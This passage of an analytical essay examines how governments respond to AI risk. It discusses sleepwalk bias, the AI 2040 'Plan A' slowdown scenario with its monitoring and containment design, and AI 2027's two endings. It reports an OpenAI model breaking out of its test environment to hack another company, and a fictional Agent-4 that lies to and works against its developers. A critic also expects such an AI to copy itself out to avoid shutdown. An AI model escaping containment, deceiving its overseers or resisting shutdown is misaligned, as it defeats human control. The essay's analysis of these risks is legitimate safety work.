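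*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) found an even larger role for private choices in the United States. Visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. The fall began before the orders and was steeper in counties with more Covid deaths. The paper measured visits rather than infections, but it suggests that a model that included legal restrictions and left out customers' fear would have missed most of the change.

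Researchers disagree about how much difference the British lockdown made. Wood's *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2021) works backwards from deaths and concludes that fatal infections were probably already falling when the lockdown began. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* (2025) concludes that infections would have kept growing without the lockdown, with an unacceptable loss of life. Even if Wood is right about the date of the peak, infections might have risen again without a lockdown.

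The Inquiry also found that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 2020. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that this figure came from modelling by Ferguson's own team, and that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as fact. The Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page records that the head of Britain's statistics regulator wrote to it about how it had presented the modelling. We can't rerun March 2020, so any estimate of what another policy would have achieved depends on a model. The 510,000 figure also depends on a model, and because the condition it assumed never came true, the lower death toll doesn't show that it was wrong.

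Forecasts of what would actually happen are easier to check, and many of them were too high. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (2021) found that Imperial's later forecasts, and those of many other models based on transmission, tended to substantially overestimate the spread even within four weeks. This was probably because people and governments reacted as things got worse, so growth was rarely exponential for long. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (2022) compared American forecasting models and found that the most valuable feature for accuracy was allowing transmission to change as people responded to risk. Yet *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* (2023) identified only one model of Covid deaths that explicitly assumed policy would change as the pandemic worsened.

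This is good evidence for sleepwalk bias in one kind of model of one disease, but the evidence came after the epidemic had begun. *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response* (2024) used simulations to test how soon researchers can estimate how strongly society reacts. They can't do it reliably before the first wave, even with good data on the disease and a correctly built model, because people have barely begun to react. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe are in the same position, and they have less reason to think their model is correctly built.

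### Two lessons for AI

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna considered what would happen if AI transformed the world gradually, over years. Institutions could then learn from earlier problems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the danger was serious. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered all of these advantages and that most institutions had wasted them. Western governments had at least a month's notice from China, but most failed to stock up on protective equipment or build enough testing capacity. As late as March, people were still calling the virus "just like the flu". Krakovna was not sure that gradual progress would be much safer than a sudden leap unless institutions improved.

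Sammy Martin's *Coronavirus as a test run for x risks* (2020) collected predictions from February and March 2020 that had proved too gloomy. One forecaster had expected at least 190 million deaths. Behavioural scientists advising the British government had been almost certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than expected. Martin called the missing factor the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, after a Terry Pratchett joke meaning "we who are about to die don't want to". People and governments react to imminent danger more strongly than forecasters expect, even when they plan as badly as expected, and they relax once the danger recedes.

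Martin thought this explained why the average number of people infected by each case in the American epidemic stayed oddly close to one, the level at which an epidemic neither grows nor shrinks. People stayed at home when cases rose and went out again when cases fell. This feedback prevents explosive growth, but it can keep an epidemic going for a long time. For a while, European governments used lockdowns to bring the number down to between 0.6 and 0.8.

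Krakovna and Martin mostly agree on the facts, but Krakovna compares the response with what competent institutions could have done, while Martin compares it with what people had predicted. Martin's comparison is the relevant one for judging whether no-response forecasts are biased. Krakovna's matters more when the question is whether the likely response would be enough, because a reaction can be much stronger than expected and still come too late. Martin allowed for this in his imagined AI crisis, where governments ignore years of warnings and then suddenly ban development, either just before the crisis or just after it is too late to help.

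Krakovna later became slightly more hopeful. Britain had delayed locking down against the Alpha variant because politicians didn't want to "cancel Christmas", but governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. Practice seemed to help, at least with a familiar threat, so small AI disasters might prepare institutions for larger ones that are similar enough.

Schubert commented under Martin's post that he also thought people underestimate responses to disaster, a tendency he had called sleepwalk bias. Martin replied that they seemed to have found the same phenomenon independently. Schubert also cited an economist friend who, on 9 March 2020, had used the idea to predict that most rich countries would avoid heavy mortality, but only by taking drastic measures. The friend was right about the measures but underestimated the deaths, at least in Britain. The friend had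 also said that economists often make the opposite mistake, modelling people as if they take the future fully into account.

### Would institutions react to AI in the same way?

Martin gathered his failed predictions after the event, and Schubert chose famous disasters that didn't happen. People may remember averted disasters selectively, and a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to remember it. Martin cites a partial check on this second problem from the researcher Anders Sandberg. If nuclear war would have killed everyone, survivors should tend to find few near misses from the years when arsenals were largest, because most worlds that came close would have no survivors. The actual pattern is roughly the opposite, which Sandberg found "weirdly reassuring".

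For ordinary disasters, researchers could study the problem empirically. They could collect predictions made before the outcome was known, including those about threats people have since forgotten, and compare the response people expected with the one that came. One of Schubert's readers proposed something like this and noted that a representative sample would be hard to find. Without one, Schubert's examples show that sleepwalk bias exists but not how common it is.

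Even if the bias is common, AI may move too fast for institutions to react. On the Inquiry's disputed figures, a one-week delay nearly doubled deaths in England's first wave. If AI's boost to programmers doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimates, it would double almost five times in the two years a law might take to pass. That doesn't mean the danger would double each time, but a reaction quick enough for one problem may be too slow for another. Martin made the same point about the virus, arguing that the actual response would have stopped it if each case had infected 1.5 to 2 people at the start, but that nothing governments tried would have been enough if each had infected eight.

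We could estimate this by comparing how long AI takes to go from a clear warning sign to a dangerous level of ability with how long institutions take to go from the same sign to a rule that companies obey. Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence on the first interval is the share of AI research that AI does itself, although more automation need not mean faster progress. Most of the relevant data belongs to the companies, so Sarma and colleagues suggest that the companies share it with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. METR's redacted report on Anthropic is an early example of such sharing.

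Institutions also need to see the danger. Covid filled hospitals and produced a daily count of deaths, yet British officials underestimated how far it had spread because so few people were tested. AI failures could be much harder to see. Sarma and colleagues describe a possible future in which AI improves rapidly inside laboratories before the public uses it, leaving outsiders with little to react to. A system might also behave well in tests and badly later. Auditors could measure part of this risk by planting known faults in AI systems and counting how many a company's monitoring catches, but they would learn less about faults nobody has thought of.

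The people best placed to react may also lack the incentive. As one of Martin's readers observed, someone who stayed at home in March 2020 protected both themselves and the public. But an AI company that pauses alone loses customers, and is hardly any safer if its rivals continue. Fear of AI could even make governments and companies speed up to get there before a rival. In that case, a forecast that leaves out the response is too optimistic, as in the earlier example of a botched race.

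Evidence about whether responses reduce the danger should accumulate well before any catastrophe. After each major advance or public warning, researchers could check whether companies spend more or less time testing their next system, and whether governments try to restrain development or get ahead of rivals. If alarming news reliably leads to shorter tests and larger budgets for rival projects, forecasters should expect the response to increase the danger.

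## What follows if governance is assumed to be good?

A response to AI can make matters worse, which raises the question of how much danger would remain if the response were a good one. The fullest attempt to answer it is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2027* also had a slowdown ending but did not offer it as a plan. The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A and thinks it "plausible enough to aim for".

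### One country chooses wisely

The scenario follows an unusual rule, which Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States makes only good choices, simply because the authors say so. Everyone else follows their own incentives, and other governments try to thwart America when it pays them to. (Alexander wrote some of the scenario but is not one of its named authors, and gives only his own opinions.)

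*AI 2040 Plan A* assumes that the US acts in everyone's best interests, so it has to explain why China would sign a deal, but not why an American president would propose one. It expects the leading American AI companies to strongly oppose the deal because they would lose power. But as *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* points out, the plan doesn't explore that problem further because of the same assumption.

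In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. The winner then chooses among five plans, which Kokotajlo orders from fastest to slowest.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races to superintelligence as fast as it can |
| C | Slows down by a few months, using up some of its lead over China |
| B | Does the same, and also holds China back with export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
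| A | Makes a deal with China to slow down, which each side can check |
| S | Shuts down the development of more capable AI |

The authors also wrote short scenarios for the plans they like less. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, negotiations fail under Plans B, C and D because the US won't let China check that America is keeping its side of the bargain. (The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses some of the same letters for different plans.) China responds to incentives the same way in every version, and only American policy differs.

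### From a deal to superintelligence

China has two reasons to sign an agreement. Its leaders share some American fears about AI, and China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. But neither government trusts the other, so each must be able to catch the other cheating.

The two governments start with chip production. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so the governments order these companies and factories to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to monitor them. The governments then look for the chips already in use. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a small city, which makes them hard to hide, and the governments use sales records to find many of the rest. Together, these methods would locate an estimated 98.5% of existing chips.

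The governments then move the chips to sites that the other side's inspectors can visit. Some of the monitoring equipment does not exist yet, and Alexander says it would take a year or two to develop. 80,000 Hours estimates that the hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

Training of new models stops while the two sides negotiate the details. It restarts only in special data centres, where the operators log and publish all the research, a policy called "total research transparency". Kokotajlo told Lawfare that other data centres would continue to serve customers in private, but the connections between their chips would be so slow that training a model there would be extremely inefficient. Companies would also keep their models' weights secret. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone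 who had them could remove its safeguards or use it in a covert project.

From the early 2030s, a ceiling limits how capable an AI may be. Both countries raise it at the same time and rate, and companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek compete underneath it. The countries stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the top human experts.

The authors chose that level because they think people could still control such an AI even if it were misaligned, meaning it had goals its developers didn't intend. The AIs work in guarded data centres whose connections to the outside are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to a person. Meanwhile, the AIs in the data centres spend several years working out how to make more powerful systems trustworthy. Around 2040, once everyone is satisfied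 that they have succeeded, governments give AI the final say over a few dangerous matters, such as launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence soon follows. Alexander says that this last step comes so quickly only for the sake of the story, and that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should let them wait.

### A slowdown with 85% growth

Even in this slowdown, life would change faster than it ever has. The American economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and governments then limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have a paid job. The rest live on a "citizen's dividend", which Alexander says rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices.

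According to a note in the scenario, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year, compared with 3% or 4% today. The argument for such figures is that factories could produce AIs able to replace human workers. The workforce could then double every year or faster, and output would grow with it.

Governments limit growth because even a small difference in growth rates between two countries would soon upset the balance of power. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America's economy would grow by a quarter relative to China's each year, and about ninefold over ten years.

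In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi thinks these growth figures are too optimistic but says the plan would survive a much smaller boom. That seems right for the inspections, which don't depend on growth. But a smaller boom would pay for a smaller dividend, and the dividend keeps tens of millions of newly unemployed voters from turning against the plan.

### Why the authors don't stop AI completely

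Plan A is optimistic that governments will make a good agreement, but not that they will keep it for long. The START and New START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for about three decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If the two governments shut AI down and the agreement then collapsed, the race would restart with little gained from the delay. Plan A therefore proposes using the time to develop expert-level AI and use it to work on safety.

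Hidden chips also limit how long the slowdown can last. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why a secret Chinese project would need more than ten years to do what an open race would finish in about one. The authors replied that it would have very little computing power. In their example, China hides the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses half of them for AI research, so the secret project has one two-hundredth as much computing power as everyone else's research.

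Kokotajlo guesses that research goes about three times slower with a tenth of the computing power. The secret project, with a two-hundredth, would then go about twelve times slower and need about twelve years for the last year of the race. But this estimate depends heavily on the guess. If research went only two times slower with a tenth of the computing power, the secret project would need about five years, and could have a superintelligence by the time the open projects paused at expert level.

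### Good governance and a 15% chance of catastrophe

The authors give a 5–20% chance that Plan A, or something like it, will happen. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if it does, the chance of total catastrophe is roughly 15%, which he compared to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He still prefers Plan A to the alternatives because he thinks humans will more likely than not lose control of AI under current conditions.

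Combining these figures gives a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. The 15% figure is conditional on adoption, which the same forecasters consider at most 20% likely.

If governance is good, most of the remaining danger is technical. A government can give researchers ten more years, but it can't make their problem easier. Tests may not show whether an AI is aligned, because a misaligned one might behave well until it no longer needs to. The authors worry most that a harmful design will get past every safeguard.

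Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could make superintelligence safe in a decade. He thinks they could plausibly do it in a few years with the help of a billion expert-level AIs, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, provided that those AIs are honest. People would therefore have to rely on AI advice when deciding whether to trust AI. Plan A deals with this by keeping the first generation under guard and checking its work. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that people and AIs working together this way would probably accept wrong answers and proceed. He still sees some value in trying, because the warning signs might persuade world leaders to shut down AI development.

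If the guards fail, *Plan A by AI 2040* proposes offering misaligned AIs rewards for cooperating. It also questions whether the AIs of 2035 would keep their word, or have enough continuity for a promise to mean anything.

The timing has also become worse since July. In the scenario, superintelligence would have come in 2030 because that was the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project, though Kokotajlo already expected it sooner. The group now expects the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a wise president who took office in 2029 would be two years late. The current American government would have to start the plan for it to work.

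### Why Kokotajlo changed his estimate

Within a month of publication, Kokotajlo apparently thought governments were slightly more likely to adopt the plan. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed him for Lawfare on 3 August, said Kokotajlo had raised the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered that of Plan D, the race, from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo didn't dispute the figures.

Frazier attributed the change to an incident in July, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, while looking for the answers to the test. Kokotajlo also mentioned a petition in which about a thousand AI company employees said the government should be able to slow AI down and should coordinate this with other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the petition, which Kokotajlo found "really encouraging" because until recently the companies had been saying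 they would follow something close to Plan D.

Plan D lost ten points but Plan A gained only three, so the other seven went to other responses, such as a short slowdown or a complete shutdown. A frightening incident made Kokotajlo much less confident that governments would do nothing, but only slightly more confident that they would do what he recommends. Forecasters who expect warning signs to produce good policy should consider these two effects separately.

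### Scenario scrutiny

Kokotajlo thinks many ambitious plans for AI "fall apart if you look at them too closely", and that their supporters don't notice because they never look. The AI Futures Project's remedy is "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by writing out a plausible world in which people carry it out. As he describes it, the method goes roughly like this:

1. Start from the present and describe, year by year, who does what to put the plan into effect.
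2. Work out the consequences, including how rivals and companies would react.
3. Look for the places where the plan fails or needs something that doesn't exist, and change it.
4. Play it as a war game, in which somebody has the job of breaking it.

People who would rather muddle through should do the same, in his view, and describe what muddling through would look like.

Plan A relies on regulators to spot dangerous research and stop it. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a critic of the plan wrote a short story about regulators trying to do this. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method, with the approval of a lenient Indian regulator. Academics notice that the company's AI seems to have become smarter, and email the American regulator, which has only 200 staff and is also dealing with complaints about biased European AI and an ocean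 data centre that harms fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies have probably copied the method. A month later, when researchers find signs that the method may make AIs more inclined to scheme against their users, the American president is busy with a war in the Middle East.

The events in this story are all quite ordinary, and they show that regulators could stop dangerous research only if they understood what they read, agreed that it was dangerous, and acted before everyone had copied it. The critic concluded that such regulation could slow progress by a factor of two at most.

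Scenario scrutiny should expose other hopeful assumptions, such as that a rival will cooperate against its own interests or that a treaty will last as long as people need it. But it can't make anyone act on what they find. Kokotajlo gives the example of the Battle of Midway in 1942. When Japanese officers tested their plan in a war game, the player commanding the American fleet lay in wait and destroyed the Japanese fleet. The officers dismissed the result because they believed the Americans didn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle.

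Plan A exempts one assumption from this treatment: that the US government will be wise. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts, called the result "selective optimism" and complained that readers can't tell which events are goals and which are there for realism. Larsen pointed him to a supplement that sorts them. The supplement helps careful readers, but it is one of more than a dozen, and most people won't read even the main scenario.

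### Does the plan assume away politics?

The AI Futures Project wanted to assume good American decisions, but some critics think it assumed much more. One reader of its blog objected that by 2028 the scenario's politicians think like AI safety researchers and treat AI and China as a single problem, when real politicians might well see two separate issues. The reader also asked why no candidate proposes a government takeover of the AI companies. That would be an easy promise to make if voters disliked AI as much as they do in the scenario, and the US has done more drastic things, such as banning alcohol.

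Others doubt that China would agree. One commentator thought its leaders might accept equality with America but never a deal that left America ahead. Another pointed out that a deal could make the Chinese people richer but weaken Xi Jinping and his circle, who would make the decision. Someone replied that losing the race would put Chinese leaders in more danger, since the winner might be able to overthrow them. That danger would give them a reason to want some deal, though not necessarily this one.

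The authors' main reply is that Plan A is a recommendation. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is good to recommend the right thing even to people who probably won't listen. Alexander adds that politicians in a crisis turn to whatever plan is ready. thezvi makes a similar point using Covid as an example. In January 2020, governments would have laughed at the idea of ordering people to stay at home and sending them money, but they were soon doing both.

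These replies work well if the scenario is a recommendation, but they don't make it more useful to someone who wants to know what will happen. Covid is also an awkward example, because the same governments that overcame their scruples acted late. Kokotajlo has conceded part of the objection. In the scenario, the US passes only minor laws until it has a deal with China. He now thinks it would be more realistic to regulate American companies first and then invite China to match the rules. So the political assumptions affected even the recommendation, which put the steps in what Kokotajlo now considers the wrong order.

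Some people object to the plan because they don't expect superintelligence at all. The writer Ramez Naam considers the threat "made up" and the controls on computing authoritarian. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the real disagreement is about whether to expect superintelligence. He thinks the plan's restrictions are a terrible idea if AI is an ordinary technology, but that doing nothing is even more naive than the plan if superintelligence is coming by 2030. He is unsure which is true and suggests that both sides should agree now on what would trigger a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, because people have already crossed many supposed red lines.

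### What happens if the deal breaks?

A good policy that failed could leave people worse off than if they had never tried it. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, argues that Plan A would pile up "dry tinder" because the world would keep building data centres during the slowdown. If the agreement collapsed, the race would restart with far more computing power than before. Kokotajlo accepts this, and estimates that a hundred times the computing power would make research about ten times faster. If the step from fully automated AI research to superintelligence would have taken a year without the deal, it might take little more than a month after the deal collapsed.

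Under the proposed system of "mutually assured compute destruction", every new data centre would have a kill switch that both the American and Chinese governments could use, so either could return the world to roughly the computing power it had before the deal. In case someone sabotaged the switches, America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. Each country could then easily seize the other's data centres, and the owner would destroy its chips before losing them. Kokotajlo thinks this is less likely to start a world war than the alternative, in which frightened governments fire missiles at each other's data centres.

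The kill switches are an ingenious idea, but they would have to work during the worst crisis the two countries have ever had. Larsen argues that building more data centres is wise only if fast progress has large benefits, inspectors can reliably verify what the chips are doing, and the means of destroying the chips is reliable too. The kill switches also wouldn't erase what researchers had learned in the meantime, so the new race would start with better methods even if it started with the old number of chips.

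Another reader of the plan would rather dismantle the chip factories and the machines that equip them. Rebuilding them might take ten or twenty years, leaving time to repair a broken agreement. One of the authors replied that this was "plausibly as good or better" than Plan A. The drawback is that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be a much bigger threat if nobody else had many.

### Is research too free?

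Another criticism, from a reader, is that Plan A controls chips but leaves researchers free to publish. If somebody published a way to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, inspecting the large data centres would be pointless. The reader wants the US and China to limit advanced AI research to people with security clearance and to punish them for sharing it, as the US already does with nuclear weapons research.

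One author replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, but was open to stricter rules if governments were willing. Another participant pointed out that the secrecy might also make cheating easier, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew an efficient method, each could use it in secret.

Plan A also expects openness to slow research down. A company that has to publish its discoveries gives them to its competitors, so it has less reason to pay for research and more reason to spend the money on chips, which inspectors can count. But a company can still profit from being first, and some researchers would prefer to work somewhere that lets them publish. One participant in the discussion says that Romeo Dean, who worked on the plan, has since accepted that transparency won't be enough and that most of the slowdown in research must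 come from regulators. Those regulators would have to be competent in every country with a leading AI company. Plan A assumes wise governance only in the United States, so the lenient Indian regulator in the critic's story is consistent with the plan's rules.

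## How do scenarios portray an imperfect response?

Plan A depends on one government making only good choices. In *AI 2027*, which the same group published in April 2025, the American government does what the authors thought it probably would, much of it unwise. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

### A busy government

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the AI race, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. At first the government is just a customer. In late 2026 the Department of Defense starts hiring OpenBrain for cyber work and data analysis, though the department's purchasing rules slow this down. In February 2027 the company shows officials its new model, Agent-2, because the executive branch is almost the only institution that can still stop it. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in their notes to the scenario that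 Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. A friendly White House can also do the company favours, such as overriding state laws or holding back its competitors.

Some officials suggest nationalising OpenBrain. The president listens instead to tech industry leaders, who warn against killing "the goose that lays the golden eggs", and only adds security requirements to the company's contract. The requirements come too late to stop Chinese spies from stealing Agent-2.

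In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the government takes many steps after the theft, mostly to stay ahead of China. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, tries to sabotage DeepCent, tightens export controls on chips and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees. Some of the government's steps make AI less safe. When its government contract starts to require security clearances, OpenBrain sidelines or fires people who sympathise with AI safety, fearing they will leak. A small group of officials plans for an AI that escapes human control, but they think this is unlikely.

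Attempts to slow AI development fail. OpenBrain's American competitors ask for regulation, but the company already has the president's support. China asks about an arms control treaty, but American diplomats don't pursue it. The British government's AI institute doesn't know how capable the newest models are, because OpenBrain agreed to share models only before public release, and it isn't releasing these.

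In September 2027, researchers at OpenBrain find signs that Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, is working against them. In October, somebody leaks their memo about it to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. The White House amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. It also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but backs off when employees protest.

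Worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The story splits into two branches when the committee votes.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| The vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| What OpenBrain does next | Makes quick fixes that hide the warning signs | Brings in outside experts, catches Agent-4 lying, shuts it down and builds models whose reasoning people can read |
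| Superintelligence arrives | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| The US and China make a deal | In 2029, when both sides' AIs are misaligned | In July 2028, when only China's AI is misaligned |
| Result | AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 | A small committee controls superintelligence and mostly uses it well |

### What the vote decides

The slowdown ending in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario also shows an imperfect response, but one that people survive. The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months. In both endings, the United States and China build robots and weapons in special zones with few regulations, and their AIs negotiate a treaty on their behalf. The American government doesn't become much wiser after voting to slow down. In December 2027, China wants a mutual slowdown, and diplomats consider everything from a joint research project to war before deciding to do nothing.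 Two months later, the president rejects a compromise with China in favour of a strategy called "We win, they lose".

The result would change if two members of the ten-person committee switched sides. The slowdown ending attributes the vote to public pressure and the members' own fears, but the leak and the backlash come before the vote and so occur in both endings. Until October 2027, officials react to events in the story. At the vote, the authors simply choose the outcome. That is reasonable if they think it could go either way, but it means readers can't learn from the scenario what would make a government more likely to slow down.

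Placing the endings side by side also makes the vote look more powerful than it is. After the vote to slow down, researchers still have to catch Agent-4 lying, and a new training method has to work within months. The heads of rival AI companies also have to let the president close their most advanced projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that this is possible only because those executives cooperate and don't sue. If each of these three steps had a 60% chance given the ones before (an invented figure), the vote would raise the chance of a good ending from nearly zero to about 22%, though a reader who compares only the two endings might think it makes survival certain.

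### Why the team wrote two endings

Co-author Eli Lifland explained the two endings in August 2026 on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, in the episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The team wanted to show what success might look like and which decisions separated it from failure. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and found it the most plausible. The second ending was harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a bad starting point.

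In AI 2027's slowdown ending, two or three months of extra work happen to be enough to make AI trustworthy. Lifland said the team tried for a while to write an ending that would turn out well even if the work took much longer, but the geopolitical assumptions it needed were so hard to make that they couldn't produce anything that seemed realistic. The team agrees that even in the published ending, nobody in charge could be very confident of success.

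This failure is evidence about the authors' beliefs, not about governments. They could invent any president, treaty or accident, and they still couldn't find a believable route from a close race in late 2027 to a long pause. When the group published a scenario with a long slowdown a year later, in *AI 2040*, it assumed that the United States would act wisely.

Their method may also have left out some of the events that make governments act. Lifland pointed out that an extraordinary event with a 3% chance each month will never appear if the author always writes the most likely next month. Yet over three years, the chance that it happens at least once is about two in three. Wars and scandals often lead to new laws, so a story without them will probably contain too little regulation, or at least too few surprises. Lifland thought the team should perhaps have included more such events, but noted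 that critics would then have attacked each one as far-fetched.

### Does the slowdown need miracles?

Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), admires the scenario but considers the race ending the only realistic path in it. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives Harms's own views and not the institute's, he writes that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". His doubts are mostly about people:

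- The American and Chinese leaders would probably treat a misaligned AI as they would treat a difficult employee, and ask for better oversight when they needed a fundamentally different kind of AI.
- If one country went back to an older model, the other would overtake it. If both paused, people who opposed the pause would take the models to other countries and continue there.
- Both governments would cheat on an agreement by doing research in secret.
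- An American election in the middle of all this would cause a huge political fight, which could easily wreck the cooperation.

Harms also expects Agent-4 to copy itself elsewhere before the committee acts, since a capable AI would have read *AI 2027* and would know that a committee might shut it down. The authors had considered this and judged that an AI in Agent-4's position would have more to lose from getting caught than to gain from escaping, because the company is about to let it design its successor. That seems right if the AI expects to win the vote, but a 6–4 vote is too close to count on.

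Another of Harms's criticisms, that OpenBrain's lead is too large, matters more for governance. *AI 2027* puts the company months ahead of its American competitors, and the scenario's most dramatic moment, a committee's vote on whether to slow down, depends on that lead. Harms expects several companies to stay close together because their researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results. If three companies were within weeks of each other, no single committee could decide whether the world slows down. The government would have to restrain all three at once, through a law or a forced merger, and either would take far longer than a vote.

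Harms and Lifland disagree less than it seems. Lifland admits that the good ending needs luck, and Harms accepts that it is an exercise in hope. They differ over how much luck it needs, and neither gives a number. Harms asked Kokotajlo to publish statistics on how often each outcome occurred in the group's role-playing exercises, which might seem a way to get one.

### What could everybody else do?

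Few people make decisions that matter in *AI 2027*, and nearly all of them are in Washington, Beijing or OpenBrain's offices. European leaders hold summits, and the rest of the world watches the weapons pile up "in horror". Vitalik Buterin, in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly where it is today. The scenario's own charts include cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If medicine has advanced that far, people should have much better protection against the biological weapons that kill them in 2030.

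In Buterin's example, better ventilation and air filtering might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four. Sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it by another factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would cut spread by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install lamps and filters. These defences don't have to be perfect, because an AI that already holds a strong position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

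The argument requires the second-strongest AI to be on our side. In the race ending, no such AI exists by 2030, because the treaty has replaced the American and Chinese systems with a single successor that serves neither country. Vitalik Buterin accepts that his defences work only if they are run by local authorities the leading AI doesn't control, and if that AI can't hack them all at once or talk people out of wanting them. He thinks the first condition depends on choices governments make in the next few years, such as whether they all buy their security systems from one company.

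He also concedes that many of his measures would be unrealistic on a short timeline. This is a serious problem, since in the story people have probably lost control by the end of 2027, before most of the new technology exists. But his objection does show that the story contains an undiscussed governance assumption, that thousands of cities, hospitals and smaller countries will do nothing useful. That assumption affects the advice a reader takes away. If nobody else can defend themselves, it makes sense to concentrate on making the leading AI trustworthy. If they can, helping one company or country get far ahead becomes more dangerous, because it removes the others' ability to resist if the leader's AI turns out badly.

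### More than two branches

Two other groups' scenarios depend less on a single vote. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, also of MIRI, describes four ways governments could respond to advanced AI. Countries could jointly build the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development, and then use them. The US government could run a national project to reach superintelligence first. Governments could leave development to private companies with light regulation, much as they do now. Or rival countries could hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Barnett and Scher conclude that every response except the coordinated halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

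In this design the response comes first and the danger follows from it, which makes it easy to compare policies. A national project, for example, swaps some of the dangers of competition between companies for a greater risk of war with China and of a few people holding too much power. But the scenarios aren't meant to predict which response governments will choose, and they don't show what would move the world from one scenario to another. The number of branches also isn't a measure of likelihood, so the fact that three of the four end badly doesn't imply a 75% chance of a bad outcome.

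The Centre for Future Generations wrote five scenarios, some with more than one ending, in which the response depends on how fast AI is advancing and how the public reacts. They give a reason why a government would respond one way and not another, which *AI 2027*'s vote and MIRI's categories leave out. But two of these scenarios with different outcomes rarely differ only in policy. A world with an arms race, for example, also has faster AI, so we can't attribute all of its extra danger to the arms race. The Centre's scenarios suit someone who wants to know what to watch for, but Barnett and Scher's are more useful for choosing a policy.

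### Letting other people play the governments

Scenario writers have to imagine what every government would do, and their own opinions inevitably affect the result. Another approach is to have people play roles, such as the president of the United States or the head of an AI company, and see what they do. Kokotajlo and his co-authors ran about 25 of these exercises while preparing *AI 2027*.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar game called Intelligence Rising. The game began as free role-play in 2018, and the paper covers 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Most had 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent.

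Each turn covers two years and works roughly like this:

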